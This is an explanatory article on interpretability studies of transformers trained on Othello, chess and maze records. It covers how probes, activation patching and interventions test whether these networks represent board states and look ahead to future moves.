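# Othello, chess and maze transformers as evidence about planning in language models

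## What are transformers trained on game moves, and why study them?

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in ChatGPT and most other current language models. Researchers have also trained much smaller transformers on only written records of games and puzzles: lists of chess or Othello moves, or descriptions of mazes followed by the route through them. These networks learn by next-token prediction, as language models do at first. They receive the beginning of a sequence, and training adjusts their weights so that they assign high probability to the token (the unit of text or notation) that comes next. A game-record transformer is a transformer trained this way on moves or maze steps.

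Researchers built these networks to study them, not to win games. They are mostly interested in a question about language models, which is whether a network that has only learned to predict the next token works out anything about later tokens before it produces the current one. Games are useful for this because researchers can compute the right later moves and write down the exact state of the game, neither of which is possible with the later tokens and underlying situation in ordinary text. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reported that a strong chess network internally represents future moves. However, that network learned from games it played against itself, with a search program choosing the moves, and it never learned to continue a text. Transformers trained on game records let researchers check whether next-token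 prediction leads to the same result.

### A short Othello record

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on records of such games. Each move is one token, the name of the square on which the player put a disc. Letters stand for rows and digits for columns. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, where nobody ever plays. Suppose a record begins

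C5 C6 D6

The network receives three positions in a word list (21, 22 and 28), not the board. The disc on D5, a square with no entry in that list, changed colour on every move. Black's C5 turned it from white to black, White's C6 turned it back, and Black's D6 turned it black again.

The colour of D5 still affects which moves are legal. White has two legal replies, C4 and E6. If the disc on D5 were still white, B5, D3, D7 and F5 would also be legal. A network that puts its probability on C4 and E6, and on none of the 55 other empty squares, has somehow predicted a consequence of facts that appear nowhere in its input.

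Training pushes towards this without stating it. For a record with moves $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the quantity that training reduces is

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

so the penalty at each step depends only on the probability that the network gave to the move in the record. If the record continues with E6 and the network gave E6 a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7. At a probability of one in a hundred it is about 4.6.

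This calculation uses neither the rules of Othello nor the aim of the game. Li and colleagues used two sets of game records. One contains 20 million games of random legal moves, in which no one was trying to win. The other contains about 140,000 games by human players, where the aim shows only indirectly, in the moves they chose.

### What happens in one forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, with no text written in between. Each token in the sequence occupies a position. The network first looks up a vector for each token, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In Othello-GPT, each vector is a list of 512 numbers, and there are eight layers.

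Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this process that most interpretability researchers now use. The vector at each position is a residual stream. A layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything that the layers so far have written. With $h_{\ell}$ for the streams after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling,

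$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

The attention part has several heads that work in parallel, each copying information from the streams at some positions into the streams at others. The MLP part (a small conventional neural network) transforms each position's stream separately. After the last layer, the network turns the stream at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

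In a language model or a game-record transformer, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the record above, the stream at C6 can take in information about C5 but not about D6. Because later positions can use what the network computed at earlier ones, the network might compute something at one move that becomes useful only several moves later. Researchers call this pre-caching.

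Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, information stays there unless a later layer removes it. So a researcher may well find information in the stream that no later layer uses.

### Look-ahead, search, and three claims that people run together

In this literature, a world model is an internal representation of the state behind the sequence (for Othello, the board) and of how moves change that state. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) points out that planning requires both a representation of states and a model of how they evolve. An accurate representation of the current board does not include how moves change it.

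Look-ahead means computing specific future moves or states inside the network and using them to choose the present output. A network could instead use a heuristic. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once. A player can find the fork by working out that the knight will capture one of the two pieces next turn. A network can also play it because a knight move is usually good in similar positions, without representing any future move. The two methods often produce the same move, so playing strength alone is poor evidence for look-ahead.

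Search is look-ahead that compares several possible continuations before choosing. A network that follows a single forced line to its end looks ahead without searching. In chess engines, "search" usually refers to a program outside the network. Leela Chess Zero, the engine that Jenner and colleagues studied, normally runs Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. They removed that program and examined only the policy network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move in one forward pass. Cruz (2025) argued in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that this network weighs alternative lines, which would make its look-ahead a form of search.

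Discussions of planning in neural networks tend to merge three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the network represents the present state, for example that D5 is black. The second is that it represents future moves, so that while computing White's reply to D6, it already has information about where Black will play after that. The third is that it uses those future moves to choose the present one, so that it gives C4 more or less probability because of what Black would do next.

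None of these claims follows from the one before. A network could represent the board perfectly and still pick its move by matching patterns. It could also carry information about Black's next move only because the features that predict White's move also predict Black's. Only the claim about use amounts to look-ahead. An accurate representation of the current board is enough to predict *legal* moves, as opposed to good ones.

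### Probes, interventions and activation patching

The usual first step is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a given fact from the network's activations. In its simplest, linear form it multiplies the residual stream $x$ by a matrix of learned weights and converts the result into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx).$$

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained one such probe for each square of a chessboard to classify the square as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of piece. High accuracy on new games indicates that the stream contains this information in a form that is easy to extract.

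A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, though. Karvonen's probes classified about 75 percent of squares correctly even when the network's weights were still random, so only accuracy well above that is informative. Researchers in other probing studies also train the same probe on randomly assigned labels to see how much it can fit through capacity alone. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the network may encode it in a form too complicated for the probe.

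Probing for future moves is harder to interpret because the best continuation in chess is a function of the position. A powerful enough probe could in principle learn to look ahead by itself, even if the network represents only the current board. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the more general point in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that success with a complex probe may show only that a property can be computed from the activations, not that the network has encoded it. This is a reason to prefer simple probes and to check what the same probe could extract from the board alone.

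Even an ideal probe cannot show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which other experiments must then confirm. Most of these experiments are interventions, in which the researcher changes the activations during a forward pass and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

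Researchers often use a probe to edit the network's internal board. The probe's weights for "my pawn is on C2" define a direction $d$ in the residual stream, and replacing the activation $x$ with $x + \alpha d$, for a suitably chosen negative $\alpha$, should delete the pawn from the internal board without changing the game text. If the network represents the board and relies on it, its next moves should be legal on a board without that pawn. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello-GPT. They adjusted the activations until their probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

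In a related method, researchers erase a direction from the network's activations and check whether its output gets worse. If it does, the erased information probably mattered, although an imperfect erasure can remove other information too. An unchanged output is ambiguous, because the network may keep a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, but overwrites the activation at one place, such as one layer at one token position, with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that place carries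 information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating this across layers and token positions shows where that information is. For a chess network, the two inputs are board positions that differ in a small detail, such as one added or missing piece.

Activations can be patched in either direction between a clean run on the original input and a corrupted run on an altered one. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run shows which activations the behaviour *needs*, while patching clean activations into the corrupted run shows which ones are *enough* to restore it. The results can differ sharply. If the behaviour depends on two components together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one has no effect. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one may have no effect.

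A patch also traces only what differs between the two inputs. If the inputs differ in the current board, a large effect shows that information about the board matters at the patched location, but does not by itself show anything about future moves. To show look-ahead, an experimenter has to connect that location to a particular future move and show that disturbing the location changes the choice of the current move. To show search, the experimenter must also find at least two continuations inside the network and show that the choice depends on how they compare.

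### From chess transcripts to Othello-GPT

The approach grew out of attempts to make language models play games. In 2020 Shawn Presser and Gwern Branwen applied GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to chess, with a filter to remove invalid moves. Later that year, in *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 2.8 million chess games in PGN (Portable Game Notation, the standard text format, which records moves such as 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3). The model produced recognisable openings, but about one move in ten was illegal. Noever and his colleagues acknowledged that a much cruder statistical method might also string together enough moves to convince a casual observer.

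Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) tested that doubt in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They trained a network with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 200,000 games, written in a notation that gives the starting and ending square of each move, so that f1b5 moves a piece from f1 to b5. When the network receives a game followed by only "f1", its next token shows where it would move the piece on that square. If that piece is a bishop and the network outputs g1, it has failed to track the piece, because no bishop can move from f1 to g1. Networks trained on enough games passed such tests with high accuracy.

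All of this evidence came from the models' outputs. The following year, Li and colleagues examined a model's internals. They chose Othello because its rules and board states are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise. *MetaOthello* (2026) follows the same design, training eight-layer transformers of the same width on several games, with 20 million sequences for each.

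### A middle case

The maze models in the comparison below come from *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023). GPT-2 is the example of a general language model because its training is simple to describe.

| Model | Training data | Training target | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT (Li and colleagues) | 20 million random legal games, or a smaller set of human games | The next move | The moves so far, one token each | A probability for each of 60 squares |
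| Chess models trained on PGN (Karvonen) | 16 million games from the public Lichess database | The next character | The game text so far, one token per character | A probability for each of 32 characters |
| Maze transformers (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | Randomly generated mazes with their shortest paths | The next token | All connections between cells in random order, then start, goal and path so far | A probability for each cell and special marker |
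| Leela Chess Zero, policy network (Jenner and colleagues) | Games of self-play | The moves that the search program favoured | The whole board, one position per square | A probability for each legal move |
| General language model (GPT-2) | 40 GB of text from the web | The next token | The text so far | A probability for each token in its vocabulary |

The game-record transformers have the same training target as general language models. Like Leela, they also have a ground truth that a program can check, which text lacks. A few lines of code can reconstruct the board after any sequence of Othello moves, so researchers can generate as many labelled examples as they need for a probe. The ground truth is even more useful for interventions, because the rules determine exactly which moves should be legal after an edit to the internal board, and the experimenter can state the expected result in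 advance. No comparable rule determines what a language model should write after an edit to its representation of, say, a character's mood.

The three families differ in ways that affect what each can show about look-ahead. A model trained on random Othello games gains nothing from judging which moves are good. A model trained on human chess games does benefit from this, up to a point, because it has to predict what a player of a particular strength would do, including mistakes. In a maze, the right first step depends on where the goal is. Maze transformers also resemble Leela in that the input contains the complete maze before the path begins, so the network does not have to infer the state from a history of moves. Leela lets attention run both ways between squares because the whole position is available at once.

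The models are also small. Those of Ivanitskiy and colleagues have roughly 1.2 and 9.6 million parameters, Karvonen's have 25 and 50 million, and Leela's policy network has 109 million. General language models are now far larger, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that may process images, code and tool commands as well as prose. Developers also train them further after next-token prediction, often with reinforcement learning. Finding look-ahead in a 25-million-parameter network would show that next-token prediction can produce it, but failing to find it there would be weak evidence about a model a thousand times the size.

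## What does look-ahead look like in a chess network trained by self-play?

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how Leela's network and its search program work together during self-play. The network has a policy head, which produces the move probabilities, and a value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search begins with the moves the policy head rates most probable, follows them into later positions, and uses the value head to evaluate those positions. It visits moves more often if they have a higher starting probability or better prospects, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

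The visit counts then become the training target for the policy head. If the search visited move $m$ in position $s$ a total of $N(m)$ times, training reduces

$$-\sum_m \frac{N(m)}{\sum_{m'} N(m')} \, \log p(m \mid s).$$

If the search made 90 of its 100 visits to a knight sacrifice and 10 to a quiet move, the penalty is lowest when the network gives the two moves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

This is cross-entropy, the same kind of loss that next-token prediction uses. A game record puts all the weight on the one move that someone played, while Leela's target spreads it over several. But if the moves in a record were drawn at random in proportion to the visit counts, the two losses would be equal on average. So Leela's policy network also learns by imitation, and it imitates the results of search. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from games in which an earlier Leela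 network guided the search.

The larger differences between Leela and a game-record transformer are the quality of the training target and the input. Leela's target is better because a search result reflects lines that a program actually examined. Leela also receives the board position as input, and some of the rules are built in. The input marks which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move, and the policy head removes illegal moves before it computes probabilities.

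Leela's policy target covers only the present move, and every new position starts a fresh forward pass. This rules out pre-caching (computing information now for use on later moves), a possibility that complicates the interpretation of any transformer trained on game records. If Leela represents a future move, that information either helps produce the present outputs or is a by-product.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

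The network has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, and one residual stream for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the final streams at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares of those moves, which gave them specific squares to examine.

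The researchers did not expect look-ahead in every position, since human players also handle many positions by judgment alone. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known principal variation (the best line of play for both sides). They counted each player's turn as one move, so the solver makes the 1st and 3rd moves and the opponent makes the 2nd. They dropped every puzzle in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10 percent probability to any of the solver's moves. They kept the remaining puzzles only if Leela gave at least 50 percent to each of the solver's moves and the small network gave at least 50 percent to the opponent's reply. They set the condition on the reply so that each puzzle would have one definite 3rd move to look for.

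Filtering left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent. In 83 percent of these, up from 47 percent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. The effects described below are generally weaker in the puzzles without this overlap.

### A knight sacrifice, layer by layer

In one of the puzzles, White can win only by moving a knight to g6, where a black pawn can take it. The knight checks the king on h8 and White's queen covers the escape square g8, so Black must capture. Losing the knight is worthwhile only because the capture takes the pawn off the h-file, which lets White's rook move from d4 to h4 with checkmate.

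Activation patching requires a second position in which the knight move no longer wins, preferably for a reason that is easy to miss. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred altered boards for each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They kept the boards that cut Leela's probability for the original winning move to under 10 percent but hardly reduced the small network's. From these they chose the one that changed the small network's output least, so that the experiment would target what Leela computes and the small network does not.

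In the knight puzzle, the two boards differ only at h6. When the researchers patched one square at a time, h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, h4 became important in the middle layers, and g6 dominated in the late layers. The early and late effects are expected, because h6 is the altered square and the network reads the score of the knight move partly from g6. But h4 has the same content on both boards, and no piece lands on it until two moves later, so any difference in its activations comes from information that earlier layers copied there.

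The same sequence appears in the averages. At layer 10, patching the target square of the 3rd move lowered the log odds of the winning move, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the two target squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50 percent to about 37 percent. The researchers found no similar effect for the opponent's reply and are unsure why. One possibility is that the replies in these puzzles are too obvious.

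### How information gets from the later move to the earlier one

If the network uses information on h4 to choose a move to g6, some component has to move that information between the two squares. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. An attention head assigns each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares a weight that controls how much it copies from one square to the other. In about 30 percent of the puzzles, this head's largest weight was for copying from the target of the 3rd move to the target of the 1st, which in the knight puzzle would be from h4 to g6.

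Setting that one attention weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero did much less. An effect this large from one weight is striking because the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights in a forward pass, but it occurs in a minority of puzzles. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, zeroing the other 4,095 weights has the larger effect.

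A second ablation concerns what happens after the 3rd move. Leela has many heads whose attention follows the movement of one kind of piece; the researchers counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the 3rd move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from copying information out of its target square, except back to the square the rook came from. The network could still use information about the move itself, but not about what the rook would attack from its new square. In puzzles longer than three moves, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. Doing the same to heads for other kinds of piece, or at a random square, had little effect. The drop is hard to explain from the current board alone, because the rook is not on its target square yet.

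### What the probe adds

Neither kind of intervention identifies the future move. For that, the researchers trained a probe modelled on the attention head. Given the target square $t_1$ of the first move, it compares the stream there with the stream at every square $y$ and estimates where the 3rd move will land:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right).$$

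Here $h_y$ is the residual stream at square $y$, and training sets the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$. After layer 12, the probe identified the right square in 92 percent of held-out puzzles, compared with 15 percent for the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

The probe could be combining useful facts about the *current* board, such as which pieces attack which squares. The random network is only a weak check against this possibility because it has not learned to compute those facts. Jenner told Filan in *38.3*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that if the probe were the only evidence, he would be quite worried about any claim about the mechanism.

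He also described two weaknesses in the interventions. Some puzzles showed no effect, even after the filtering. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often damaged the network's play, but so did other changes of a similar size. The team had no result in which adding a direction made the network choose a different move. So the probe identifies the future move and the ablations show that something on its square matters, but no experiment edits the representation of the future move and changes the current move as predicted. Researchers have made the corresponding edit to the representation of the current board in Othello-GPT.

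### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz repeated the experiments on longer puzzles and sorted them by which moves share a target square. The knight puzzle has the pattern 112 because its first two moves land on one square and its third lands on another. This sorting showed that the mechanism is more specialised than it appears from the averages. Head 12 in layer 12 matters most for 112 puzzles, while patching any single head has little effect on 122 and 123 puzzles. Head 12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and head 17 in the same layer matters more when it does not.

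In five-move puzzles, the target of the 5th move had a strong effect on the choice of the current move in the pattern 11223, a moderate effect in 11234 and hardly any in 11233. Cruz found the same order for the 3rd move in shorter puzzles. Both for moves 1 to 3 and for moves 3 to 5, the effect is largest when the opponent captures on the square the solver just moved to and the solver then moves somewhere else. There are exceptions, but a mechanism that recurs at different depths looks more like a general procedure than a store of separate positions.

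The evidence for look-ahead is weak by the 7th move. Patching that move's target square has a small effect, and a probe for the square does only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. "Seven moves ahead" is also less far than it sounds, because the count includes the present move and the opponent's replies. The 7th move is the solver's fourth turn.

All of these puzzles have one clearly best line, so they could not show search. To test for search, Cruz looked for positions in which Leela gave at least 30 percent probability to each of two first moves, and each move led to a definite reply and a definite 3rd move. Out of about 4 million puzzles, 609 qualified. Patching the 3rd-move square of one line often raised the probability of the *other* line's first move. Head 12 in layer 12 also appeared to copy information back along each line separately.

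The network therefore seems to represent two futures at once, each supporting its own first move. It is less clear whether anything inside the network compares them. Move probabilities add up to one, so weakening the support for one move automatically raises the probabilities of the others, and the futures may be compared only when the network converts its final scores into probabilities. An informal test that Jenner described to Filan avoids this problem because it used the network's evaluation of the position instead of its move probabilities. In a few positions with two ways to start a mating sequence, disabling one left the evaluation high, while disabling both made it fall. The team never turned this into a systematic experiment.

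In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the question of parallel lines by starting with candidate moves. They used BT4, a newer and wider Leela network, and trained substitutes for its attention and MLP parts that split the computation into many features, of which only 30 are active per square in each part. To trace a candidate move, they switched off each active feature and measured the change in the move's probability. They kept the features that mattered, connected those that affected one another, and called the resulting graph a reasoning pathway.

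Of the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves, about 13 were shared on average, or 7 percent of the combined set. In positions where the network was confident, the overlap fell to under 2 percent. Switching off a feature in those positions changed later features in the same move's pathway by 67 percent on average, but later features in the other move's pathway by less than 2 percent. BT4 apparently processes its candidate moves in parallel, with little exchange between them, which fits the idea that it compares them mostly at the output.

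One of their examples also shows what the pathways contain. White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave that move only 29 percent, against 36 percent for a pawn capture. Switching off one early feature, which detects White's own pawn on g2, raised the mating move to 91 percent. When Lin and colleagues copied a feature for the defensive reach of Black's rook onto h7, as if the rook protected that pawn, the mating move fell to 9 percent. These features describe attack and defence on the current board, so separate pathways for separate moves are not yet evidence that the network follows each move into later positions. The substitutes are also imperfect, and in some layers they miss a substantial part of the original output.

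### Solutions that the network finds and drops

That BT4 example involved a mate in one. Sandmann and his colleagues found a more systematic failure in the network that Jenner's team had studied. They used a version of the logit lens, a method for reading a prediction from the middle of a network. For a given layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed what remained through the policy head to get the moves the network would favour if it stopped there. Playing strength measured this way rises from an Elo rating of about 350 at the input to 1,670 after the penultimate layer and 2,268 for the whole network.

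The network sometimes ranks the right move first in an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Using filters like those of Jenner's team, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles. The same filters gave 23,601 solved puzzles, so forgetting is not rare. Most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate.

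The look-ahead mechanism evidently still operates on the forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles to test whether the network had found the right move by luck, since a network that offers a different move after each layer will sometimes do so. The target square of the 3rd move again had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers. Removing the single weight in head 12 of layer 12 again cut the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. Probes found the 3rd move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles.

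Something else must then override it. The researchers used terms from an older, hand-written chess evaluation to measure how far each layer's preferred moves improve king safety, create threats and so on. Early and middle layers favour aggressive moves, and late layers shift towards safer ones. Near the end of the network, they then added a vector to the residual stream that made the opponent's threats count less in the choice of move. With this steering, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

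That is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that steering only lets the network play solutions that look-ahead had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more and fail 129 it had solved before, and it also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward attacking play, so pushing the network towards attack will produce some right answers whether or not it had worked them out.

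The training target does not explain these errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the right move, so the loss would have favoured the solution had these positions occurred in training. The network seems instead to apply a heuristic that works in ordinary games to positions where that heuristic fails. A wrong move from a transformer trained on game records is therefore poor evidence that it did not look ahead.

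### Could it all be pattern recognition?

One critic of Jenner's paper accepted the measurements but not the conclusion. A network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, White covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the check. This pattern would span several moves and include whether the rook can use h4, so damaging the activations on h4 would disrupt it, and a probe could read the rook move from it. On this view, the experiments show that the information is present and matters, but not how the network obtained it. Cruz likewise concedes that his results cannot settle whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

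The critic argues that a network that follows moves to their consequences should be able to handle unfamiliar combinations, while one that relies on patterns needs to have seen enough variations of them in training. The critic therefore tested Leela on composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games, and also checked its value head. If the network picks the first move of a forced mate because it has followed the line to the end, it should also evaluate the position as winning.

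Leela found the winning move in a little more than half of 1,895 problems that had only one. Yet its estimated chance of winning was only around 40 percent for the mates it solved, compared with around 30 percent for those it missed. Deeper mates were no harder for it than short ones. White was winning in every problem, but the estimate fell towards zero when White was far behind in material. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of the network's strength, but allowed that look-ahead might contribute occasionally.

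Jenner replied that many of these problems are probably so hard that Leela gets the first move right by luck, because the move looks natural. His team had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the small network could solve. He agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But he did not accept a sharp line between patterns and algorithms. A network might learn the knight sacrifice for exactly those squares, or for the mirror image as well, or for any pawn that cannot safely capture, and each of these rules is more general than the last.

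The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. The composed problems are evidence against a strong, general calculating procedure, but Jenner and colleagues never claimed to have found one. The ablations and Cruz's recurring patterns suggest that Leela doesn't rely on a large collection of unrelated memorised positions, because the same few heads do similar work across thousands of puzzles and at more than one depth. It is still unclear how far this shared mechanism extends beyond the tactics that came up in Leela's training.

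The critic proposed training a network both to choose the best move and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, but leaving one tactical theme out of the mate labels. If the network can follow its own predicted moves to the final position, it should still recognise mates with that theme. Jenner expected the result to depend on how broad the missing theme is and on how much computation the two outputs share.

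## What does Othello-GPT compute?

Jenner and colleagues could study future moves without first checking whether Leela represents the current board, because Leela receives the whole board before every move. Othello-GPT receives only the moves so far, so it is not obvious that it represents even the current board. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps an unbroken line of opposing discs in at least one of eight directions, so legality depends on which player owns each disc at that moment.

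### Legal moves without memorised games

Li and colleagues trained one network on 20 million random games and another on about 112,000 human games, and gave neither any information about the geometry of the board. The 60 tokens start out as random vectors, so nothing marks B4 and C4 as neighbours. The researchers then tested the networks on new games, checking at each step whether the move rated most probable was legal. The network trained on random games picked an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, the one trained on human games 5.17 percent, and an untrained copy 93.29 percent. The gap between the two trained networks may be due as much to the quantity of data as to the style of play.

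A low error rate could also come from memorised games. To test this, Li and colleagues generated another 20 million random games, none of which began with C5. Every game of Othello opens with C5, D6, E3 or F4, so this removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data. The network trained on these games still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent, although it had never seen any of the missing sequences.

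That result rules out a lookup table of games. The network could still rely on smaller regularities, because C5 occurs as a later move in the remaining games and different orders of play can lead to the same board. The researchers therefore examined the network's activations.

### A board that the network uses

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly. Their error rate never fell below 20 percent, compared with 27 to 29 percent on a network with random weights. The researchers then tried a probe with one hidden layer,

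$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)\big),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. After the seventh of the network's eight layers, this probe had an error rate of 1.7 percent on the network trained on random games. On the same layer of a random network it was 26.2 percent, hardly better than the linear probe. So the extra power of the probe was not enough to reconstruct the board from any scrambled record of the moves. The trained network must have done most of the work. On the network trained on human games, the best layer gave an error rate of 9.4 percent.

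To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. For the record C5 C6 D6, an edit that turns D5 white leaves the three tokens alone and adjusts the activations at the last position until the probe classifies the disc as white. The adjustment follows the slope of the probe's own error,

$$x' = x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy between the probe's output and that board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. If the network relies on the internal board, probability should now also appear on B5, D3, D7 and F5, the four moves that a white disc on D5 would make legal.

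When Li and colleagues edited a single layer, the next layer partly restored the original disc, probably because it still had access to earlier, unedited information. They therefore repeated the edit at each of the last five layers.

To score the results, they took as many of the network's top moves as the altered board has legal moves, then counted the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. Each mistake therefore counts as two errors. Without an edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board. The edit reduced this to 0.12, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions. On a second set of 1,000 boards, which no sequence of legal moves can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned from examples what to play on those boards, so this is strong evidence that its predictions depend on the squares separately.

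### Why the linear probes failed

Li and colleagues concluded that the internal board was nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this result came from how the discs were labelled. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and the player about to move changes every turn. These are the labels for the same short record:

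| After the move | Player about to move | Disc on C5 | Disc on D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 (Black) | White | black, so yours | black, so yours |
| C6 (White) | Black | black, so mine | white, so yours |
| D6 (Black) | White | black, so yours | black, so yours |

The label for C5 changes every turn even though the disc there never changes colour, while the label for D5 stays the same as its disc flips every turn.

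To recover a disc's colour from this representation, a probe has to combine the disc's label with whose turn it is. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let $s$ be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. If black is 1 and white is −1, the disc's colour is the product $ms$. If the activations hold $m$ and $s$ along separate directions, a linear probe can compute only a weighted sum, $am + bs + k$.

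No choice of weights gives that sum the right sign in all four cases. It has to be positive for the two black cases, $(m,s) = (1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and adding those two sums gives $2k > 0$. It has to be negative for the two white cases, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, which in the same way gives $2k < 0$, a contradiction. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why Li's second probe succeeded. A linear probe trained only on White's turns would also succeed, because on those turns "mine" always means white.

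When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, linear probes classified 90.9 percent of them correctly after the first layer and 99.6 percent after the seventh. The errors fell from about six squares per board to roughly one square in every four boards. Linear probes for black, white and empty stayed at about 75 percent. They could still identify the empty squares, because whether a square is empty does not depend on whose turn it is.

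The relative labels are also the natural ones for the task, because the rules for a legal move mention only a player's own discs and the opponent's, never black or white. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point this out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. They obtained almost the same accuracies at each layer, and their linear probe also worked on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

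A linear representation makes editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer, instead of adjusting the activations step by step. When they changed the owner of a disc, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with Li's method. When they erased a disc, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for Li's method. Like Li, they had to edit several layers before the predictions changed.

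The network might also keep a second copy of the board that the probe misses. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked for this after the sixth layer, where their linear probe was 99.4 percent accurate. They removed the directions that the probe used and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33 percent, which is chance for three labels. The network therefore appears to have only one linear copy of the board at that point, although this test would not detect a nonlinear copy.

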